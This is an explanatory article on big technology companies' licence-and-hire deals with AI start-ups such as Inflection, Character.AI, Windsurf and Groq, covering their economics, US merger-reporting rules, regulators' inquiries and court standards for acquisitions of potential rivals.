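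The $30 million waiver covered claims by both Inflection and its shareholders. Founders and directors owe legal duties to their company, so investors could sue them for leaving with its best staff. Hutchinson sees the licence fee as partly a way to buy off such claims. The best evidence for this comes from Google's deal with Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. People working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal that they didn't know what the company would do with the licensed technology.

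Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to other businesses. Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and loosened the limits on how the company could spend it. Microsoft also had the engineers it had just hired give Inflection some help during a transition period.

### Who gains compared with an ordinary sale

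In an ordinary sale, every shareholder normally gets the same price per share, apart from any priority that investors have negotiated. A licence-and-hire deal lets the buyer make separate payments to the people it hires. Suppose a buyer would spend 100 on a start-up in which the founders own 30 percent, investors 50 percent and other staff 20 percent. In a sale, they would receive 30, 50 and 20. If the buyer instead pays 60 for a licence and 40 to the founders in their new jobs, and the company passes on the whole fee to shareholders, the founders receive 58, the investors 30 and the other staff 12. The founders negotiate the deal, so they have a conflict of interest.

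Late investors fare worst because they bought at the highest valuation. Inflection's second-round investors valued it at $4 billion, and some backers hoped it would eventually be worth over $1 trillion. A 10 percent gain within a year is a decent return on a loan, but venture funds need a few very large successes to make up for their losses on the rest.

Broughman and colleagues conclude that the large technology companies chose this structure to get around merger law. The start-ups were worth a billion dollars or more and weren't about to shut down, so the cost of a formal purchase would have been small relative to their value. The New York Times reported that executives at Meta and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, had designed their deal with regulators' attention in mind. Hutchinson emphasises speed, since hiring a team requires no merger agreement or waiting period.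 The two explanations largely overlap, because much of the delay in a purchase comes from merger review.

Microsoft gave the CMA a different reason, saying that it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for a second one or for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent" but pointed to additional motives, which are redacted in the published decision. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but an incumbent that wanted a rival product to fade could give the same one. Because Microsoft hired Pi's developers instead of buying Pi, it did not have to keep the chatbot running or announce its closure.

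### The six main deals

Every price in the table comes from press reports. An asterisk marks a price that the companies did not disclose when they announced the deal. The last column describes what happened to each company in the months after its deal.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved | The company left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million* | Two founders and nearly all the staff | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
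| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | $330 million* | The remaining founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Gave up its own large models to concentrate on AI agents |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion* | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot service but moved to other developers' open models |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | About $14 billion for 49% of the shares | The chief executive and some senior technical staff | Continued as a separate company |
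| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion* | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Sold to Cognition three days later |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion* | The founder, the president and an undisclosed number of others | Continued its cloud service under a new chief executive |

The price is least certain for Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia Licenses Groq's Inference Tech, Hires Leadership*, CNBC reported a price of $20 billion in cash, and Nvidia and Groq declined to comment. The $330 million figure for Adept comes from unnamed sources. Adept's investors reportedly got back the $414 million they had put in, so some of that money must have come from cash the company had not spent.

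Meta's deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares. Of the roughly $14 billion it paid, $12.8 billion was to go to Scale's shareholders as a dividend. Investors did well, but the company was in a difficult position because its customers included Meta's competitors. Within weeks, the press reported that Google and OpenAI were moving work elsewhere. After SpaceX bought Cursor, its customers had a similar reason to worry.

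Nvidia had already done a smaller deal of this kind. In September 2025 it reportedly spent over $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a chip start-up it had invested in, and to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and other key staff.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sold an AI coding tool that competed with Cursor. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, which were popular with Windsurf's customers. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

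OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology under their partnership and sold its own coding assistant. The press reported that Windsurf did not want Microsoft to get its technology. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out, and on Friday 11 July Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Google reportedly spent $2.4 billion on a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and pay for the new employees. It took no stake in the company.

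About 40 people went to Google and more than 200 stayed, led by Jeff Wang, previously head of business. Many of those who stayed had expected to share in a $3 billion sale. Wang negotiated over the weekend with Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, and on Monday 14 July Cognition announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf. The purchase included the product, the brand, the intellectual property and a business with $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, including those too new to have earned any stock. Three weeks later, according to press reports, it laid off about 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave.

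Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million. If the reported prices are right, Google and Cognition together paid roughly $2.65 billion, close to OpenAI's offer, and more than 90 percent of that went on a licence and a few dozen people. The remaining business was worth more than its price suggests, because Wang was selling in a hurry and without the founders. Even so, the split shows why an incumbent can license the technology and hire the team without buying the company.

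OpenAI had wanted to buy all of Windsurf but acquired none of it. Windsurf's customers kept the product because Google's licence was non-exclusive and another company wanted the rest of the business. In November 2025 Google launched its own coding tool, Antigravity, with Mohan among its leaders, so those customers had at least as many coding tools to choose from as before.

### Does the deal remove a future rival?

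Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all been training general-purpose models but retreated to applications after their deals. A licence-and-hire deal could therefore remove a potential competitor even if the start-up's product survives. Kazimirov suggests judging such deals by how close the two companies' products were, whether the buyer paid a premium, whether the licence was exclusive and what the start-up stopped doing. By these criteria, he considers Google's deal with Character.AI the most likely to have harmed competition, followed by Microsoft's with Inflection and then Amazon's with Adept. Character.AI had a popular product, and Google paid its investors about 2.5 times the value of their shares in the 2023 funding round. Adept had never released a product to the public.

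None of these deals is clearly a killer acquisition. The buyers assigned the people they hired to similar products, which suggests they did not intend to stop the work. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a technical co-leader of Google's Gemini models, and Adept's chief executive, David Luan, set up a laboratory at Amazon to develop AI agents. Customers could still be worse off, because fewer independent companies were developing models.

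The loss from such a deal depends on how strong the start-up would have been. The CMA concluded that losing Inflection as an independent developer was unlikely to reduce competition substantially. In February 2024, Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had under 5 percent of UK visits to chatbot websites, while Microsoft and OpenAI, which the CMA counted together, had most of them. Pi had not achieved lasting user growth, and competitors could easily copy its distinctive feature, an emotionally attentive style. These figures exclude app users, but the CMA also consulted competitors and potential business customers, who saw nothing special in Inflection's models.

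Defenders of these deals also argue that the start-ups might have failed anyway. Training a leading model costs so much that even a well-funded start-up can fall behind, and Character.AI and Google gave that as the reason for Character.AI's change of direction. Broughman and colleagues reply that none of these companies was close to liquidation. Both may be right, since a company can have enough money for another year's salaries but no realistic way to pay for its next model. But such a company could have moved into applications with its founders still in charge, and would probably have been a stronger competitor there.

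A non-exclusive licence lets the start-up offer its technology to others, but it is a weaker defence of these deals than it looks. The CMA noted that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without continued development, so a start-up that has lost its researchers owns a model that keeps losing value. Windsurf was easier to rescue because it had paying customers and a finished application that could run on other companies' models.

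Nvidia's deal with Groq has the clearest competitive overlap of the six deals. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI models, and Groq designed a competing chip and sold computing time on it. Groq announced that it would stay independent and that its cloud service would continue without interruption. That service could run for years on existing chips, so its survival would be weak evidence of continued competition. Better evidence would be whether Groq designs new chips or another company buys a licence, which Groq is still free to sell.

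### Hoarding staff from a competitor

The buyer may be worried about a rival other than the start-up. Benkert and colleagues model two competing incumbents and a start-up in an unrelated market. Either incumbent can buy the start-up for its staff. Each knows how well the team would suit its own business but not its competitor's, and one incumbent bids first.

Suppose each incumbent earns 100 and the start-up earns 10. A well-matched buyer would earn 130 after hiring the team, and its competitor's profit would fall to 80. A badly matched buyer would earn only 106. The team is worth 6 to the badly matched buyer and 10 to the start-up, so paying 10 for it looks like a mistake.

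The badly matched incumbent may still buy if it bids first. If it declines, its competitor may turn out to be a good match, buy the start-up and cost it 20. If there is a 50 percent chance of this, declining is worth 90 on average, while buying is worth 106 − 10 = 96. In general, the badly matched incumbent buys if

chance that the competitor is a good match ≥ (price of the start-up + profit now − profit after a badly matched purchase) ÷ (profit now − profit if the competitor makes a good purchase).

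Here that is (10 + 100 − 106) ÷ (100 − 80), or 20 percent. Benkert and colleagues call the result *talent hoarding*. The staff still work, but they produce less than they would at the start-up or at the competitor. If an incumbent bought a patent it couldn't use well, it could sell or license it to the competitor, and both would gain. It can't do that with engineers, because it doesn't own them.

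A ban on such purchases could help or hurt customers, because each purchase takes away the start-up's product but also lets them gain from a more efficient incumbent. In the model, the case for a ban is strongest when the chance of a good match between the team and the incumbent is moderate. If the chance is low, badly matched incumbents don't buy, and if it is high, most purchases put the team where it is most productive.

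Hoarding is less likely if both incumbents know about the start-up and bid at the same time, if the start-up can bargain for a large share of the gain, or if many incumbents compete. AI fits all three conditions fairly well. Inflection and Character.AI were famous companies valued at more than $1 billion, and several rich companies wanted their researchers. In *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025) also doubt that a company under such pressure to innovate would hire people it could not use well. They work for Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, but say the views are their own.

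A company may want to keep people from a competitor even when hiring them wastes no talent. Google had good reason to want Windsurf's leaders, and an extra reason in July 2025, when OpenAI had just been trying to buy the company. The model also covers minority stakes, which can serve the same purpose as a purchase if they let the holder block a sale to a competitor. Such stakes waste less talent than full purchases but happen more often.

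### Lower pay where few employers compete

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) offers an explanation for why a company that wants a start-up's engineers would pay the start-up's investors when it could simply offer the engineers more money. Buying the start-up leaves the engineers with one fewer employer to choose from. This increases the company's *monopsony power*, which is an employer's power to pay workers less because they have few alternatives.

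Suppose an engineer produces 100 at a start-up that pays her 50, and she values its mission or freedom as much as another 20 in pay. She would produce 130 at the incumbent. If the incumbent tries to hire her directly, the start-up will offer up to 100 to keep her, so the incumbent has to pay her 120 to match that offer and make up for the 20 she would give up. It gains 10. If it buys the start-up instead, nobody bids against it. It pays the owners 50 for their lost profit, pays her 50, and gains 30. She ends up with 50, which is less than both the 120 she would get from direct hiring and the 70 her start-up job was worth to her before the incumbent appeared.

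The purchase can also move her to an employer where her work is worth less. If she would produce only 110 at the incumbent, the incumbent would still gain 10 by buying the start-up, even though she and the start-up's owners together got 120 from her work before.

Licence-and-hire deals fit this model only in part. The buyer doesn't own the start-up, but the start-up doesn't make a competing offer because its board has agreed to let the team leave. It therefore matters how many other employers would make one. Caminade and colleagues cite the European Commission's view that the market for AI staff is dynamic, and a Japanese survey that found people leaving large companies for start-ups. Wages for famous researchers are hardly being held down, but an ordinary engineer in the same deal has fewer offers and less say, and is more likely to lose out.

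### Whether hired staff stay

An incumbent can hoard the people it hires only as long as they stay. Bar-Isaac and colleagues review the research on technology companies bought for their staff. Chatterji and Patro (2014) identified 98 such purchases between 2009 and 2013. The average purchase brought in about six people, and 90 percent of them stayed more than a year.

Employees who join a company through an acquisition leave sooner than other recruits. Ng and Stuart (2022) used LinkedIn profiles to compare them with similar direct hires at the same kind of company, and found that acquired employees stayed 1.75 years on average and direct hires 3.1 years. Kim (2020) used US census data and found that direct hires were 15 percent more likely to still be in their jobs after three years. According to Caminade and colleagues, Ng and Stuart also found that the most senior and most educated people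 were the most likely to leave. Verginer and colleagues found that the biotechnology inventors they followed also left more often after a takeover.

These studies are the best evidence that the harm from such deals may be temporary, but most of the employees studied worked at small companies and had little say in the sale. Suleyman, Shazeer and Mohan chose to move and got senior jobs, which should make them more likely to stay. Their pay may also be spread over several years, and if so, it would not be surprising if they left soon after the last instalment.

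When researchers hired in these deals leave early, they spread knowledge through the industry, which benefits customers, but they don't restore the competitor that disappeared. Inflection had to rebuild from almost nothing in March 2024, after Microsoft hired most of its staff, and a researcher who leaves Microsoft two years later will probably found a new company or join a large one rather than return to Inflection.

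High turnover is also consistent with both theories of harm. People whom an incumbent hired mainly to keep them from a competitor would probably leave or lose their jobs sooner, and Benkert and colleagues' model predicts more layoffs in some downturns. Bar-Isaac and colleagues suggest that people who especially value start-up life are more likely to join an incumbent when it buys their start-up, so employees who join that way are more likely to leave for another start-up.

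### What investors do with the money

Investors in a start-up that has lost its team can put their payout into new companies. Hutchinson notes that a venture fund's own rules may let it reinvest the money if it comes back soon enough. Broughman and colleagues worry that authorities will block licence-and-hire deals as well as ordinary purchases. By their count, US authorities challenged 14 start-up purchases between 2020 and 2023, up from five between 2011 and 2019. The count is approximate, because they made it with ChatGPT and had a research assistant check four of the years, but the increase is clear. If both kinds of deal became difficult, investors would have fewer ways to get their money back and might fund fewer start-ups.

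This defence depends on investors being paid well. Investors in Scale and Character.AI were, but those in Adept only broke even, and those in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple hired in 2025, reportedly did not recover all their money, according to Caminade and colleagues. An investor who expects the founders to leave for a large company just as a start-up becomes valuable will pay less for its shares. Staff who accept low pay in return for stock face the same risk, as Windsurf's staff did for a weekend.

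Hutchinson proposes that investors protect themselves by contract. They could ask for a larger guaranteed payout, a right to put the company up for auction when such a deal is proposed, or a share of the founders' future earnings. They could also ask for a veto, though founders seldom grant one that broad. A veto could stop a start-up from signing the licence and the waiver, but the founders could still resign. It would mainly raise the price that the buyer has to pay the investors.

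## Which deals the authorities get to see

Investors can bargain for protection against a licence-and-hire deal, but customers depend on a competition authority, which first has to find out about the deal. US authorities usually learn of a deal because the companies report it, but most deals are too small to need a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites an FTC analysis suggesting that reportable deals make up 15 to 20 percent of all deals. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 reported deals in the year to September 2026. If the FTC's share still holds, between 10,000 and 14,500 other deals went unreported.

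Congress created the duty to report in the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976. Until then, companies could close a harmful merger before the government had examined it.

### How large a deal has to be

The threshold rises most years. On 17 February 2026 it went from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. The threshold applies to the value of what the buyer will hold after the purchase, counting the target's voting shares, its assets, and stakes in it if it is not a corporation.

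Deals above $535.5 million must be reported regardless of the companies' size. Deals between the two thresholds must be reported only if one company has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million, according to Much Shelist's *2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Revisions Announced by FTC*. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical buyer with $10 billion in sales and ignores exemptions.

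| What the buyer does | Report needed? |
|---|---|
| Buys a start-up for $100 million | No, because the price is too low |
| Pays $400 million for a start-up with $5 million in sales and $10 million in assets | No, because the start-up is too small |
| Pays $400 million for a start-up with $50 million in the bank | Yes |
| Pays $600 million for a start-up of any size | Yes |
| Pays $600 million for a non-exclusive licence and hires the founders | Often not |

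The second row matters most for small software companies, which can build a valuable product with few assets. Start-ups that train large models have usually raised enough money to exceed the asset threshold. Price alone excludes other deals, such as Doximity's purchase of Pathway in August 2025 for $63 million, half the price threshold at the time.

Companies can also adjust a deal to keep it below the reporting threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that purchases of competing drug projects bunched just below an earlier threshold. The FTC and the Justice Department may still challenge a deal that needed no report, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they rarely do.

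### What the companies have to disclose

A killer acquisition is hard to spot from sales figures, because the project the buyer means to stop may have no sales yet. A new filing form that took effect in February 2025 required information about products in development, the companies' other acquisitions in the past five years, and who would be able to influence the merged company, including minority shareholders. The FTC dropped a requirement in an earlier draft for information about employees, which might have helped the authorities spot deals made to acquire staff.

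Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's new merger form. The law lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate", which the judge took to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The government had estimated the extra cost at about $139.3 million a year in executives' and lawyers' time. The judge found that the FTC had not proven any benefit, since it could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have caught. He added that 92 percent of reported deals lead to no investigation or further questions, so most companies would bear the extra cost without any benefit.

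Any authority would struggle to list the mergers it missed. If a filing on the old form didn't show that a target was developing a rival product, the FTC might never have learned of the problem. The judge's point about the 92 percent is stronger, because the FTC could ask for detail only where the two companies' work overlaps.

The cost looks small beside the price of a reportable deal. The authorities received more than 3,000 filings on the new form, so $139.3 million comes to at most about $46,000 each. Two filings would cost about 0.07 percent of the price of the smallest reportable deal. Estimates of the extra work differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FTC expected the average filing to take 68 hours, up from 37. *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, gives 68 hours as the increase.

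The old form is back in use while the FTC appeals. In May the appeals court paused the case until 31 December 2026 because the authorities expected to propose a replacement by then, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). No proposal had appeared by early December. After a proposal, the public would have at least 60 days to comment, DLA Piper (2026) notes, so a new form is unlikely before well into 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce argues that the authorities should revise the old form instead of the one a court has found unlawful, according to the National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026).

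### Why a licence and job offers may need no report

A better filing form would not tell the authorities about deals that companies don't have to report. Hiring a start-up's engineers does not involve buying its assets, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with the start-up. Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules* (2026) describes both arrangements as often falling outside the filing requirement. An incumbent may therefore have to report a $140 million purchase of a small software company but not a licensing and hiring deal worth billions.

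Unlike the other deals, Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI raises the question of whether the shares carry votes, since only voting shares count toward the reporting requirement. The authorities generally can't publish the reports they receive, so outsiders can't easily learn whether a company filed one. Buyers can postpone a report by taking *convertible securities*, which they can later exchange for voting shares. In their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the FTC and the Justice Department complain that the deal may already have removed a competitor by the time of the exchange.

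An existing regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, could apply to some of these deals. If companies use a transaction or other device to avoid the duty to report, the authorities disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal. For a licence-and-hire deal, they would have to show that the companies chose the structure to avoid reporting, and that the deal was in substance a purchase large enough to report.

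Both steps can be disputed. A company may say it wanted the team quickly, which is hard to distinguish from wanting to avoid review, though internal emails about regulators would help. On substance, the authorities could point to a start-up that can no longer develop its product. The company could reply that the start-up still owns its technology and can sell it.

### Pressure on licence-and-hire deals

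The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection in June 2024 and made an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept the following month. In May 2025 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI.

On 16 January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a television interview that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires". He wanted to make sure they were not a way around merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes a separate concern among officials that a company may use such a deal to weaken a young competitor until it can no longer compete, without buying it. A company could do this even if it did not have to report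 the deal.

On 4 February, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter that called the Scale, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and urged both authorities to block or reverse any that broke the law. According to the letter, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment. This is good evidence that the deal weakened Scale, but weaker evidence that it harmed competition, because the customers who left could take their work to Scale's rivals.

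In their March request for comments, the FTC and the Justice Department described an "uptick" in unreported transactions that in practice eliminate a competitor. They included deals that combine a licence with hiring and leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable", and asked whether the filing rules adequately capture such transactions. This suggests they doubt that the existing rules are enough, even with the regulation on avoidance.

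In a September 2026 article, the National Association of Attorneys General suggests that state antitrust enforcers may also want to watch these deals, because a start-up can lose its ability to compete while remaining legally independent. The association accepts that a deal may speed up innovation by bringing a technology to market or giving a start-up resources it could not otherwise get.

### The inquiry into Nvidia and Groq

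According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported on 9 September 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department opened the inquiry shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters gives the price as $17 billion, while the senators' letter gives $20 billion.

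An Nvidia spokesperson said the Groq deal showed the American system "working as designed" and benefiting inventors, founders and customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that the spokesperson defended the deal's result but didn't address whether Nvidia chose its structure to avoid review. She expects a case to be difficult, because antitrust law mostly deals with changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia's licence gave it no control over Groq.

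The department could seek a fine if it finds that Nvidia mishandled the deal. Failing to file a required report is an offence in itself, so the department would not have to prove that the deal harmed competition. For comparison, the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty over alleged filing violations, Robinson reports. That is between 1.25 and 1.5 percent of the reported price of the Groq deal. A fine of that size would not deter a buyer who expected to gain more by avoiding review.

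The New York Times thinks the department is unlikely to try to undo the deal. If the department sued and won, a court could perhaps cancel the licence or limit how Nvidia uses the technology, but it could not realistically send Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and his colleagues back to their old jobs. Review before closing therefore matters more for a deal built on hiring than for the purchase of a business, which a court can order the buyer to sell. The department doesn't appear to have announced a result.

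The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection even though Microsoft had bought no shares, which suggests that an authority can look beyond a deal's legal form. It cleared the deal, so reviewing more such deals would not necessarily mean blocking many.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

Large companies can also gain influence over an AI developer without hiring its team. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships and investments between AI developers and the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet and Amazon. The senators' letter quotes the report's warning that such partnerships might risk "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms".

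A partnership leaves the developer's team and products in place, so the main worry is that the developer will compete less hard with its investor, rather than that a product will disappear. The filing rules exempt some share purchases made "solely for the purpose of investment". The FTC and the Justice Department are considering whether to state explicitly that a shareholder that influences how the company competes, for example on prices or quality, can't use this exemption.

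### What wider reporting would catch, and what it would cost

If Congress removed the condition about company size, companies would have to report every purchase above $133.9 million, including the one in the table's second row. A lower price threshold would cover deals like Pathway's. Congress could also count a buyer's small purchases together. The HART Act, a housing bill before Congress, would treat all the homes a buyer purchases in a calendar year as one purchase. If the same rule covered start-ups, a company that bought five in a year for $30 million each would have to report.

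Licence-and-hire deals are harder to define. A rule that counted licence fees towards the $133.9 million threshold would have covered Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq, but also every large software licence in the country. Limiting the rule to deals in which more than half of a start-up's staff moved would exclude ordinary licences, but also Character.AI, which lost about 30 of its 130 people, and Windsurf, which lost about 40 of more than 240.

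A narrower rule could apply when a company pays for a licence and hires the licensor's founder or chief executive within six months. It would have covered all five deals and few ordinary ones. A buyer could get around it by waiting seven months to hire the founder, but that is a long delay when AI products improve so quickly.

The trade group NetChoice (2026), whose members include many technology companies, opposed even the longer form, arguing that it suited neither the text of the law nor an economy that depends on innovation. Its members have an obvious interest in fewer filings, but after the Texas ruling the FTC would have to show that the benefits of any new rule outweighed its costs. As evidence, the authorities could use what they learn about Groq and Character.AI to show what happened to competition after unreported deals.

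Start-ups have their own reason to object, because a wait can threaten a sale. If a start-up spends $2 million a month and has $10 million left, the usual 30-day wait would leave it with four months of cash. If the authorities demand more documents, the review may outlast that cash unless the buyer or the start-up's investors provide more. Reviews can also run well past the legal minimum. In December 2026 the FTC sued to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying UniFirst, two months after both companies had certified that they had complied with its demands.

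A longer wait would make this worse. A 2022 bill in Congress would have extended the first waiting period from 30 days to 120, which would leave the start-up in the example with one month of cash. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, supported a longer period because the 30-day limit was set when the authorities received fewer and simpler filings.

For most sellers, however, reporting a deal means about a month's wait and some legal fees, because the authorities ask no further questions about 92 percent of reported deals and can end the wait early on request. The risk is greatest for a start-up that is short of cash and whose best offer comes from a direct competitor. The authorities also have the most reason to examine such deals, so a general exemption for struggling start-ups would exclude some of the sales that reporting is meant to catch. A shorter review deadline for companies that can show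 they are running out of money would reduce the harm to them and still let the authorities see the deal.

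## How a court decides whether buying a future rival is unlawful

An authority that learns of a deal in time still has to convince a judge that the deal is unlawful. The judge has to predict how the market would develop with and without the deal, and a young company provides little evidence for either prediction.

### What the authority has to prove

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of another company's shares or assets. Courts ask whether there is a "reasonable probability" that a deal will harm competition, a standard that goes back to the US Supreme Court's *Brown Shoe* decision (1962).

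The authority first defines a market, which is a group of products that customers treat as substitutes, and shows that the deal is likely to reduce competition in it. The companies can reply that this evidence is misleading, perhaps because new competitors are about to enter the market. If the reply is convincing, the authority has to produce more evidence, and it carries the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

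In an ordinary merger case, an authority can rely heavily on market shares to show harm to competition. Rancour, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) explain in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* that an authority can typically claim a presumption of harm if two competitors would together hold 30 percent of the market. A start-up with no sales adds nothing to the buyer's share, so the authority cannot use this presumption.

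Judges may look beyond current market shares. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court let a coal company's buyer show that the company's past output overstated its strength, because it had used up or committed most of its reserves. The National Association of Attorneys General suggests that an AI start-up's small sales may instead understate its future strength.

### Two theories about a company that has not entered

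If the target is a potential competitor, the authority can argue that the target would have entered the market and made it more competitive, a theory lawyers call *actual potential competition*. It can also argue that the established sellers were already competing harder because they feared the target's entry, a theory called *perceived potential competition*.

The requirements for the two theories, actual and perceived potential competition, come mainly from *United States v. Marine Bancorporation* (1974), in which the government failed to stop a Seattle bank from buying one in Spokane. Both theories apply only to markets with few competitors. For actual potential competition, the potential entrant must have had a feasible way to enter the market without the merger, and its entry must have been substantially likely to increase competition. For perceived potential competition, existing sellers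 must have seen the company as a likely entrant and moderated their behaviour as a result.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether actual potential competition is a valid theory, and lower courts have disagreed about how certain the entry must be, with some requiring clear proof and others a reasonable probability.

The FTC's 2022 lawsuit to stop Meta from buying Within tested both theories. Within made Supernatural, a workout app for virtual reality headsets. The FTC argued that Meta, a leading headset maker, would otherwise have built its own fitness app. The potential competitor was therefore the buyer, but the legal tests are the same.

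On 31 January 2023 Judge Edward Davila refused to stop Meta's purchase. He accepted actual potential competition as a valid theory and agreed that fitness apps for virtual reality were a market. But he took "reasonable probability" to mean noticeably more than 50 percent, and the FTC's evidence did not meet that standard. Meta had the money and the engineers, but it lacked experience in producing workouts and had made little progress on its idea of adapting its game Beat Saber for fitness. The FTC also failed to show that existing fitness apps had behaved differently because Meta might enter. The FTC did not appeal, and Meta completed the purchase.

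If courts required a greater than 50 percent chance that an early-stage drug would have reached the market, they would allow almost every killer acquisition of one, because most drugs fail. The theory of perceived potential competition rarely helps challengers either, because an unfinished project that competitors don't know about can't influence their prices.

### Competition between unfinished products

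In January 2026 the FTC won a case about unfinished products by treating their developers as existing competitors. The case concerned severe aortic regurgitation, a heart valve leak that affects over 100,000 Americans. The only approved treatment was open-heart surgery, and nearly three-quarters of patients went untreated. JenaValve and JC Medical were the only companies running US trials of a replacement valve that doctors could insert through a catheter.

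In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a large maker of heart valves, secretly agreed, within two days, to buy both JenaValve and JC Medical. JenaValve's chief executive was "totally blindsided", and an employee remarked that Edwards had "just bought the AR [aortic regurgitation] market" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Plaintiff's Petition for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The JC Medical purchase was too small to report and had already closed (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Seal the Valve, but Not the Deal*, 2026). The FTC sued over the $945 million JenaValve deal, arguing that Edwards could pick one valve and discard the other (Fierce Biotech, *FTC wins case blocking Edwards' $945M JenaValve takeover*).

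Edwards replied that there was no market to harm, because no valve of this kind was on sale in the United States and one might never be. Judge Rudolph Contreras instead defined a market for researching, developing and selling the valves. Both valves had been through clinical testing, and the companies expected to sell them within a few years. In an internal forecast, JC Medical assumed that it and JenaValve would share the whole US market through 2035. Foreign developers couldn't easily catch up, because US approval normally requires US trials.

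Judge Contreras refused to presume from market shares that the deal would harm competition, because it is less clear that fewer competitors means less innovation when products are unfinished. According to the law firm Weil's *FTC's first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger*, he relied on company documents showing that the two developers competed over speed, valve sizes, trial sites, doctors and planned prices. He halted the deal on 9 January 2026, and the companies abandoned it. Weil describes the ruling as the first in which the FTC persuaded a court to block a merger between companies whose overlapping products were years from approval.

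This approach avoids the question on which the FTC lost the Within case. The authority has to prove only that two companies were racing to develop a particular product and that the deal would end the race, not that the product would probably have succeeded. But the approach works only if the buyer has its own project in the race. The ruling was also preliminary, so the FTC had to show only a reasonable probability that the deal was unlawful.

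No court ruled on Sanofi's deal with Maze Therapeutics. Sanofi was the dominant seller of treatments for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, which were given by infusion. It agreed to license a pill that Maze had tested in an early trial. In December 2023 the FTC sued, alleging that the licence would remove a threat to Sanofi's monopoly, and Sanofi dropped the deal at once. Five months later Maze found another licensee, the Japanese company Shionogi, which paid $150 million upfront.

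### The monopoly route

The authority can also challenge a purchase under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, but only if the buyer has a monopoly. Courts usually look for a market share of at least 60 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Under this section, the authority may need less proof of what the young rival would have become.

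This easier standard comes from *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). Microsoft had used contracts and technical restrictions against Netscape's web browser and the Java programming technology. Neither could replace Windows, but both might have let programmers write software that ran on any operating system. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that nobody could reliably work out how the two would have developed if Microsoft had left them alone, and that Microsoft should not benefit from this uncertainty. The government therefore had to show only that the conduct was "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to Microsoft's monopoly.

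Lawyers disagree about whether this standard covers purchases, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators say it doesn't. The Supreme Court has said that the Clayton Act should be easier to violate than the Sherman Act, which is hard to reconcile with a purchase breaking section 2 of the Sherman Act but not section 7 of the Clayton Act.

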